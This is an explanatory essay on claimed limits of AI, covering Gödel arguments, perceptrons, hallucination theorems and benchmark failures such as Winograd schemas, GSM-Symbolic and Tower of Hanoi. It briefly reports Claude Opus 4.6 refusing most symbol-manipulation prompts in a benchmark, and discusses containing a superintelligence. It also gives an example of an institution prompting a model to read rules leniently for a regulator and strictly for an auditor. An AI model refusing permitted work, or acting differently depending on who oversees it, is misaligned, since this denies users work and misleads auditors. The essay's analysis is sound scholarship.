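A contradiction shows only that at least one of the assumptions is false. Penrose rejected the assumption that F captures his reasoning, but David Chalmers argued that the assumption that one can know one's own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction by itself, and rejected that instead. If Chalmers is right, the contradiction is not evidence for or against people being machines.

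Mathematicians' past mistakes are another reason to doubt that they can be sure of their soundness. Drew McDermott pointed out that nobody refuted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem until 1890. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that only what they hold to be "unassailably" true counts. But Kempe's proof presumably seemed unassailable to the people who accepted it. The philosopher Stanisław Krajewski later argued that every possible variant of the argument ends in a vicious circle, an inconsistency or the acceptance of a false statement.

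Gödel himself drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas thought Gödel clearly rejected the second possibility, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

The bridging premise is weak too, at least for the machines that people now use. Turing said in a February 1947 lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (cited in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). The arithmetic that runs a language model follows fixed rules, but the model's statements about mathematics are not theorems of a consistent system. The model guesses, sometimes wrongly, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent it from writing that some system's G is true and giving the reasons a person would give.

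Lucas held that Gödel's theorem would still apply to a fallible machine that corrects itself. To make this precise, he would have to consider only the statements that the machine never retracts. But the theorem is about systems whose theorems a program can list, and in general no program can list these statements, because it can't tell whether the machine will later retract one.

### Exclusive-or and the perceptron

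Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book on single-layer networks, *Perceptrons*, contains impossibility theorems that are much closer to engineering. The simplest case is *exclusive-or*, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single unit multiplies the inputs x₁ and x₂ by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold t. Otherwise it outputs 0. To compute exclusive-or, it would have to satisfy four inequalities:

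- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t ≥ t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the last inequality, so no weights work and training cannot find any.

A second layer solves the problem. Two units each add the inputs with weights of 1. One has a threshold of 0.5, so it detects whether at least one input is 1, and the other has a threshold of 1.5, so it detects whether both are. A final unit gives the first unit a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, and has a threshold of 0.5.

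| x₁ | x₂ | At least one | Both | Difference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The book's theorems were more general. Minsky and Papert allowed a first stage of fixed detectors, each taking input from part of a picture. They proved, for example, that a perceptron can compute whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector takes input from all the points. Exclusive-or is the two-point case.

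Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could compute such functions, but nobody had a good way to train them. They wrote that there was no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to the many-layered version. They were open that their view of the extension as "sterile" was an "intuitive judgment" and not a theorem, and they called explaining or rejecting it an important research problem.

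It turned out to be wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised *backpropagation*, which works backwards from the error in the output to find how to adjust each weight in the earlier layers. Exclusive-or was one of their test problems. The theorems are still true of the machines they describe, but people who took them as a verdict on neural networks in general wrongly assumed that the same limits applied to all networks. Brains are made of nerve cells and can compute exclusive-or, which should have made them suspect that the obstacle was the arrangement of the units rather than the units themselves.

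### Learning without assumptions

The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, seem to limit every learning machine. They show that, averaged over all possible functions, every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a learner has seen six of the labels. There are four ways to fill in the other two. If all four are equally likely, any method of guessing gets one of the two right on average, even one that ignores the data. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, lists one such theorem for learning from labelled examples and another for optimisation. It also lists "free lunches" in continuous spaces and in coevolution, where some methods can do better than others overall.

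The argument that no machine can be a good general learner depends on the premise that the world's problems are an even mixture of all possible functions. In such a mixture, changing one pixel in a photograph of a cat would make every label equally likely again. The real world is not such a mixture, and if it were, people couldn't learn from experience either.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a good model exists for any particular computable function. Whether a method finds it depends on the method's *inductive bias*, the assumptions about likely patterns built into its design. Convolutional networks, for instance, detect the same small patterns all over an image, which works well for natural photographs. The theorems rule out a learner that succeeds without any assumptions, but not one whose assumptions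 suit everything people want it to learn.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

A newer argument is about the time that learning would take. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and can use any method of machine learning, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Dr Ingenia draws samples from a distribution D of situations and the ways people behave in them. The task is to find a program A, no larger than a given size, such that

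Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ contains the ones a person might display in s, and n is the length needed to describe the situations. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The program only has to beat that chance by a margin ε(n), which can be small but must not shrink too fast as n grows. Dr Ingenia does not have to succeed every time.

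The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies inputs labelled 0 or 1 and promises that either a small, efficient program predicts every label, or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to determine which is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that, given a standard assumption in computer science, this problem is *intractable*, meaning that the time needed to solve it quickly becomes impractical as the problem gets larger. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method of learning, one could run it on these inputs and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, the answer would be "perfect", and otherwise "chance". That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so Dr Ingenia cannot have such a method.

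Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be like a human mind, and will be a "decoy" at best. They accept that people are also subject to the limits of computation and that the mind may be a computation. They deny only that engineers could find the right program by learning from data. Van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim in 2026 in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*.

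Guerzhoy found that the gap in the proof comes from using D in two ways. The task description defines D as the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, because the method has to work on any samples that Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. Human behaviour has far more structure than an arbitrary distribution of this kind. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. A method might therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail on labels from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can recover it. The proof shows that no method can efficiently learn every function that is easy to compute, which was already well known.

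He also showed that the same reasoning would rule out tasks machines can already do. Every step of the proof still holds if we replace human behaviour with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to test image recognition, yet neural networks learned to assign those labels years ago. The proof would even show that machines can't learn to tell dark images from light ones.

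A defender could reply that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes functions of any difficulty. Guerzhoy doubts that people actually do this. Even if they do, the data might include their written working, which could make learning much easier. Without the working, the problem can be hard but uninteresting, such as predicting messages encrypted with a secret random key.

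This objection defeats the proof as it stands, though Guerzhoy acknowledges that it doesn't show human behaviour is learnable. It also undermines the claim that a real engineer's task must be at least as hard as Dr Ingenia's. Dr Ingenia has perfect data, which makes the task easier, but must also handle arbitrary distributions, which may make it much harder.

Even a repaired proof would limit only how closely machines can resemble people, and a program could differ from people in countless situations because it makes fewer mistakes. Van Rooij and colleagues expect rigorous tests to keep revealing differences between machines and people. They may well be right, but many people who reject the theorem expect the same.

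### Proofs that language models must hallucinate

A language model *hallucinates* when it produces a plausible falsehood, such as a reference to an article that does not exist. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define a formal world in which a computable function f gives the correct answer to every question. In this world, a model hallucinates whenever its answer differs from f's. They use results from learning theory to show that no model can learn every computable function.

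The basic idea is a *diagonal argument*. We can list the models as M₁, M₂, M₃, … and the questions as q₁, q₂, q₃, …. We then choose f so that its answer to q₁ differs from M₁'s, its answer to q₂ differs from M₂'s, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question.

It follows that no model can be right about everything in every such world. But one could list people instead of models and choose f in the same way, so the argument doesn't put machines at a disadvantage to people. It also doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about things people actually ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem and proves that, with enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can become negligible. The two results are compatible because even an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being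 asked. For instance, infinitely many possible questions are longer than any book, and hardly anyone asks them.

A statistical argument comes closer to explaining what models do. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala considered facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If many of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. A *calibrated* model, meaning one whose probabilities are accurate measures of confidence, has to assign some probability to these missing birthdays. Because the training text doesn't show which dates are right, the model will sometimes produce false ones. The rate of such errors is at least roughly the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

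"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" proves its result for calibrated predictors of text, which language models resemble most after the first stage of training. Kalai and Vempala note that developers increasingly use later training that reduces hallucination but makes the models less calibrated, as their theorem would lead one to expect.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues extended the analysis to show that the usual training objectives lead to errors even when the training data contains none. This result doesn't depend on predicting the next word or on any particular kind of neural network. They also asked why models go on guessing after further training. When they told DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

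Their explanation is that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, and an honest admission of ignorance is worth nothing. They proposed that tests should state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth on average

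p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a mistake costs three points, so a model gains by answering only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but by Xu and colleagues' definition it hallucinates almost constantly, because "I don't know" is not the correct answer. The two papers do not contradict each other, since they define hallucination differently, but anyone who relies on a model's answers has good reason to prefer the definition that doesn't count abstaining as hallucination. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers whom a court fined $5,000 for submitting research that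 contained invented cases. Those lawyers would have lost only some time if the model had answered "I don't know".

A useful model has to answer far more than a fixed list of questions, though, so it needs to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Better scoring rewards accurate estimates but doesn't guarantee that the model can make them.

### Finding the assumption to drop

People who fear powerful AI also use impossibility proofs. *Impossibility Results in AI* lists "uncontainability", and in 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody could be sure of containing a superintelligence. They relied on a theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether running it would harm people. The theorem doesn't prevent engineers from checking *some* programs and refusing to run the rest. Software verification already works this way, although no algorithm can decide, for every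 program, whether it will stop. The theorem leaves open the hard practical question of whether engineers could check a superintelligence.

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026) argues more broadly that every coherent and sufficiently expressive "finite syntactic system" has at least one theorem that it cannot produce on its own. Buono applies this to AI systems, legal systems, economic models and the formal system in which he proves it. A limit that AI shares with courts and economists is no reason to trust people over machines. It is also unclear whether a real legal system counts as coherent, since judges sometimes contradict one another.

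*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) treats impossibility results as design specifications. One of its theorems is about Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms, in which a group makes a decision by having each participant report how much it values the options and then pay the cost its participation imposes on the others. Under the usual assumptions, nobody can gain by lying. But a language model's preferences may depend on its prompt, and the theorem shows that with two or more such agents, at least one will do better by deviating from the rules under some assignment of prompts. For example, an institution could prompt its model to interpret rules leniently when a regulator asks and strictly when an auditor does.

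The paper states that this result does not show that every mechanism fails for language models. It also assumes that the agents know their own preferences under the prompt they receive, and allows that a mechanism of this type might still provide weaker guarantees if they don't. A designer could therefore stop participants from choosing a different prompt for each audience, or look for a mechanism that still works when preferences depend on the prompt.

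## Reasoning from a machine's mistakes to its limits

Many critics, instead of looking for a theorem, test the machines and see where they go wrong. Their most striking finds are mistakes on questions that a child could answer, and they often argue as follows:

1. The system fails at something people find easy.
2. So it lacks the general ability that the task calls for.
3. So its successes at harder tasks are shallow.

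The second step assumes that anything with the ability would also manage the easy task. This is a fair assumption about people, since someone who can solve equations can nearly always add. But the tasks that are easy for a machine are often different from those that are easy for a person. A pocket calculator, for example, can multiply ten-digit numbers but can't recognise a cup.

A failure might be evidence for any of these conclusions, and each needs its own kind of support:

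- *This model fails at this task.* A fair test that gives the same result when repeated is enough.
- *This method will keep failing.* The failure has to persist on new questions when people build better models by the same method.
- *The model's correct answers come from a shortcut.* This needs evidence about the correct answers. Researchers had it for BERT, whose score fell to chance when they removed clues such as the word "not".

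Critics often show that one model fails and then announce one of the broader conclusions.

### Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made up of examples similar to Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen. He called them *Winograd schemas*, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first one. A schema is a pair of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence ending in "small". "It" refers to the trophy in the first version and the suitcase in the second. A program is given one of the two, chosen at random, and has to say what "it" refers to. Any clue in the rest of the sentence points to the same answer in both versions, so relying on it gives the wrong answer half the time. Guessing scores 50 per cent, while people score close to 100.

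At a contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance scored 57.1 per cent in 2018. Scores reached 72.5 per cent in May 2019 and 90.1 per cent that November. The successful systems were language models that researchers had trained further on many similar pronoun questions.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) concluded that solving the schemas is no substitute for common sense, even though Ernest Davis and a co-author had helped Levesque develop the test. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter had written to warn Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow problem and learn nothing about understanding. Another researcher warned that a smart graduate student could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student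 when he built the system that scored 72.5 per cent.

There is good evidence that the models of 2019 relied partly on shortcuts. When researchers wrote a much larger set of schemas and filtered out those with statistical clues, the best model scored about 79 per cent, while people scored 94. The failures of 2016 may still show that the programs of that time lacked common sense, since a program that had it should have passed, but they were no reason to expect machines to go on failing.

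### Trick questions for GPT-2 and GPT-3

In January 2020, Gary Marcus published sentences that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had completed badly. GPT-2 gave the total as five when told that someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another. GPT-3 came out a few months later and usually got such questions right. That August, Marcus and Davis published new questions for GPT-3. In one, you pour a little grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and are very thirsty. GPT-3 wrote that you drink it, then added, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis had chosen questions they expected to be hard, so the results showed what kinds of mistakes GPT-3 made but not how often it made them in ordinary use.

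In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried the old questions on a newer version of GPT-3, which answered most of them correctly. He predicted that each larger model would avoid the blunders of the one before. Marcus objected that the published questions might have got into the training data, and that OpenAI was paying people to correct its models' mistakes. If so, the models might have improved only on the known questions. This was a reasonable worry, which can be tested with new questions. Current models handle new everyday questions of this kind well, so much of the improvement must have been general.

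The same year, Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debated on Aaronson's blog what such mistakes show. Pinker separated the scientific question of whether people use language as GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether scaling would produce humanlike AI. He regarded the trick questions as experiments on the scientific question. His other evidence included how much more language GPT-3 had needed than a child does. Fixing the mistakes in later models doesn't refute his argument on the scientific question, because a model that makes no mistakes could still work very differently from a person, as an aeroplane flies differently from a bird.

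Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making such blunders, because he thought they lacked a model of the world and that huge training sets could at best compensate for this. He also called "general intelligence" a meaningless goal, since every kind of intelligence serves particular goals in a particular environment. Aaronson asked him to imagine a simulation of Einstein's brain running thousands of times faster, which would surely be more capable than any person, whether or not one called it general intelligence. Pinker's doubts about blunders held up poorly. He had remarked that nobody was using GPT-3 to write legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake one. About a year later, a court fined lawyers who had submitted cases invented by ChatGPT. They had been wrong to trust it, but people had clearly begun to use such models for real work.

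### Counting letters

In 2024 many people noticed that leading language models said there were two r's in "strawberry". Models receive text as tokens, so a token such as "berry" reaches the network as a single item rather than five letters. To count the r's, a model must have learned how its tokens are spelt. The mistake is therefore weak evidence about how well the model reasons.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, usually got the answer right by spelling out the word before counting. This method also worked for other words, but only when the model used it. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it counted three b's in "blueberry" for some users. Models that work through the letters or run a line of code now count them reliably, though text is still divided into tokens, which caused the original mistake.

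### Five small kiwis

GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems, had been public since 2021, so models could have learned some of the answers. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled in each one 50 times with different names and numbers. A model that had learned the method should do equally well on every version. Most of the 25 models did somewhat worse on the new versions. The small model Gemma2-9B fell from 87 to 79 per cent, but GPT-4o fell only from 95.0 to 94.9. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

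Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez retested 20 of the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026). They took into account that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems, and found a statistically significant change in only eight models. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained the change in about half of those eight. This part of the original result therefore gives little support to a general claim about reasoning.

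Another experiment in *GSM-Symbolic* is stronger evidence. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding irrelevant clauses like this one lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9 to 63.1 per cent and that of o1-preview, the best model, from 92.7 to 77.4.

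Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give these problems to people. In a well-known French study from around 1980, researchers told 97 primary-school pupils that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked how old the captain was, and 76 of them calculated an answer from the numbers. School problems rarely include unneeded numbers, so pupils learn to use them all, and language models may have picked up the same habit from similar text. This supports the view that some correct answers come from a shortcut, but it also shows that using the shortcut doesn't prove an inability to reason.

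Irrelevant clauses were still causing mistakes in 2026, although the effect seems to have shrunk in English. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tested models on a rebuilt version of the problems. When the models reasoned step by step, adding a sentence that contained a number but didn't change the answer lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. A clause that only seemed relevant lowered it by about twice as much. An extra sentence without a number made no measurable difference, so the added length did not cause the mistakes.

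The effect is larger in Bengali, which makes up much less of the training data. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that two irrelevant details lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20 per cent. In *DAGGER* (2026), models trained to reason at length before answering lost 14 to 20 points, while one small model without this training fell from 54 to 13 per cent.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

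Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, studied *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. They used puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- *Tower of Hanoi.* Move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
- *Checker jumping.* Swap the red and blue checkers in a row that has one empty space, by sliding or jumping forwards.
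- *River crossing.* Take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
- *Blocks world.* Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

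The Tower of Hanoi gets long very quickly. To move n discs, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the n − 1 discs on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Ten discs take 1,023 moves, and a single wrong move can spoil the answer. If the chance of getting each move right is p, and the solver never corrects a mistake, the chance of a perfect solution is p multiplied by itself once for every move:

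| Discs | Moves | Chance of success if 99% of moves are right | If 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A solver with a steady error rate of 1 per cent would thus appear to collapse at about eight discs, roughly where the models failed, even if it lost no ability at that point.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, argued that the experiments had measured how much the models could write. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 discs fits within a limit of 64,000 tokens, but a solution for 13 does not. Lawsen acknowledged in a revised version that the models had failed long before reaching that limit. He suggested that they were choosing to stop early, and one had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

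Shojaee and colleagues answered that the models were making wrong moves, not just stopping. With eight discs, the first mistake came after about 40 of the 255 moves. This answers the point about output length well, but it doesn't rule out ordinary slips. A solver that gets 2 per cent of its moves wrong will make its first mistake after about 50 moves on average, however many discs there are. They also found that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they turned off the random choice of tokens, but a program can make slips without randomness.

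Lawsen was right that some of the puzzles had no solution. A boat that holds three can't get six or more pairs across the river under these rules, and the original paper had counted every such case as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases and pointed out that the models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles. With a boat for four, it reliably got 100 pairs across. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. In the Tower of Hanoi, it still failed at around eight discs even when asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of a single answer can't have been the whole problem.

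Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues compared this to a student wanting to use software in an integration exam. The comparison is fair if the exam tests whether someone can carry out the steps by hand. But when people know a method and lose their place on move 300, we don't usually conclude that they can't reason. On the other hand, the program is in many textbooks, so writing it doesn't show that a model could have discovered the method.

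Marcus defended the paper. He accepted that many people also make mistakes with eight discs, but thought we should expect a machine to do better, as computers have done on this puzzle for decades. That is a good reason not to rely on a language model alone for long exact procedures, but not to think that it reasons less well than people do.

### Slips in long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated knowing what to do from doing it. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named some of the words each turn and asked for a running total of their numbers, a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. A model with 32 billion parameters got the first step right almost every time, but was wrong more than half the time within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out its working. Its error rate also rose as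 the task went on. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards.

Reasoning models did not have this problem with earlier mistakes, and they completed many more steps. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 in one go, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If a model's error rate is constant and p is its chance of getting each step right, it has a 50 per cent chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake. That is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent. An improvement that hardly shows on a short test can therefore make a big difference to a long task.

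Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh request, and repeated the request until one answer was k votes ahead of the others. If there are only two possible answers and each vote is right with probability p, the right one wins with probability

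1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 99 per cent, a lead of three votes gives about a one-in-three chance of getting all million moves right, and a lead of four gives about 99 per cent. This shows that unreliable steps need not make the whole system unreliable. It doesn't show that a language model could solve the puzzle alone, because people divided up the task and built the voting system.

Voting helps only when the most common answer is right. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that most moves in checker jumping were easy for the models, but that o4-mini and GPT-5.2 each got a few moves wrong more than half the time, so more votes only confirmed the mistake. Letting the models work out several moves ahead before committing to one helped a good deal. The hard moves also differed from model to model, so Pushkin and Abbé concluded that these moves were not a universal limit.

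### Potemkin understanding

A student who can define a sonnet can usually recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same is true of models. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme. The paper names such cases after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

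They argue that exams work because people can misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions will expose anyone who has misunderstood it. If models can misunderstand it in other ways, they may answer all of those questions correctly and still not understand the concept.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40 per cent of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40 per cent of those that involved editing one. When they had to recognise examples, they were wrong about 28 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where guessing counts as 1.

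This is good evidence that a correct definition is a less reliable sign of understanding in those models than in a student. It is weaker evidence that the models' mistakes were inhuman, because Mancoridis and colleagues did not set people the same tasks. They gave examples of mistakes that they thought no person who understood the concept would make. But many people can define the sunk-cost fallacy, which is persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it, and still commit it.

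The argument about exams also applies to failures. If a model's pattern of abilities differs from a person's, a mistake that would show a person had misunderstood a concept may not show the same about the model. Anyone who dismisses a model's successes because of this difference should also consider it when interpreting the model's failures.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows of a language, from *performance*, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. Tired people make grammatical mistakes without having forgotten the grammar. Few people can follow "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" when they first hear it, but with a pencil and some time they can work out that the dog chased the cat and the cat bit the rat. Linguists attribute the initial difficulty to the listeners' limited memory rather than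 to their knowledge of English.

Performance can also exceed competence. A pupil who has memorised the answers performs well without knowing the subject, as BERT did when it relied on the word "not".

People who compare humans with machines often apply this distinction to only one side. A sceptic may blame a person's mistakes on tiredness but a machine's on a lack of understanding. An enthusiast may blame every mistake a model makes on a badly worded prompt but count every success as ability. Both should test their excuses by removing the supposed obstacle. A pencil helps people who misread the sentence about the rat, which suggests that poor memory was the obstacle. Spelling out the word also helps models count its letters, as we would expect if tokens caused the miscount.

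Researchers also have to test people and models under comparable conditions. Some had reported that language models handled nested sentences of this kind worse than people did. In 2022 Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received training and the models had not. When he put a few examples in the prompt, a large model did better than the people.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) includes a clear case of a low score that is weak evidence about competence. It presented problems from a mathematics competition in 13 altered formats, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 per cent of its accuracy. But the model had refused to process most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. The refusals matter to anyone who wants to use it for such problems, but they don't show whether it could have solved them.

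### How long the failures lasted

| Failure | Published | When systems succeeded | How general the repair was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 2010–11 | 2019 | At first, extra training on similar questions |
| GPT-2's everyday mistakes | January 2020 | Mid-2020 | Mostly general, from a larger model |
| GPT-3's everyday mistakes | August 2020 | Mostly by 2022 | Unclear at first, later general |
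| Counting letters | 2024 | September 2024, with lapses | Works when the model spells out the word |
| Irrelevant clauses in arithmetic | October 2024 | Smaller but still present in 2026 | Partial, and weaker in Bengali |
| Tower of Hanoi beyond about eight discs | June 2025 | November 2025, with 20 discs | Specific, since people divided up the task |

Developers have a special reason to fix famous failures like these, so the table may make failures in general look more short-lived than they are. Even so, an embarrassing mistake by one model has been a poor guide to what the next models would do.

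Some weaknesses persist. On the altered competition problems, two open models lost about half their accuracy, while GPT-5.4 lost 3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8. The gap suggests that sensitivity to unusual formats is not inherent in language models, though all four showed some. Models also still invent facts. The statistical argument about birthdays makes this more likely to be a lasting limit, though a model can avoid many of these errors by looking things up or declining to answer.

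To tell a lasting limit from a temporary one, researchers need to test for the failure in several generations of models, using new questions each time so that nobody can train on the answers. A limit of the method should also appear in models from different developers and remain when the models have more time to work. Models' trouble with certain moves in checker jumping doesn't meet these criteria, because the hard moves differ between models and looking ahead helps. It is still unclear whether irrelevant clauses expose a lasting limit. A critic who thinks they do could predict, for example, that in two years the best models will still score at least five points lower on unpublished problems when such clauses are added.

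## Changing definitions and unequal standards

Suppose a critic says that a task requires intelligence, and then a machine does it. The critic can either credit the machine with some intelligence or decide that the task never required any. Critics have chosen the latter so often that enthusiasts accuse them of moving the goalposts. Their reasoning has this form:

1. Task T was supposed to require intelligence.
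2. A machine has now done T.
3. But this machine is not intelligent.
4. So T did not require intelligence after all.

The argument is valid, but its strength depends on why the critic is sure that the machine isn't intelligent. If the critic can point to something else the machine lacks, the machine's success has taught the critic something about T. But a critic whose only reason is that it is a machine would say the same after any success, so T was never really a test of intelligence.

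Optimists, by contrast, start using terms like "understanding" or "general intelligence" more loosely when a machine falls short of what people used to mean by them.

### The AI effect

In *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI, Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox". Once a program can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence, so researchers are left with the problems they haven't solved. Others call this the *AI effect*. Software that reads printed text or recognises speech, for example, began as AI research, but few people would now call it intelligent.

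A popular summary is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which Douglas Hofstadter attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler in 1979. Tesler later said he had been talking about *intelligence*, which he defined as whatever machines haven't done yet. Hofstadter's version is only about what people call AI, and it does no harm if they stop using the term for spam filters. But under Tesler's definition of intelligence, "No machine is intelligent" is true whatever machines do, so we learn nothing about machines from it.

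Hofstadter changed his mind about whether chess requires thought. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought it would take a program with general intelligence, which might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He said one could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping wings. He was still unimpressed years later, when he asked in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* what anyone could learn from Deep Blue's very good chess about how people play.

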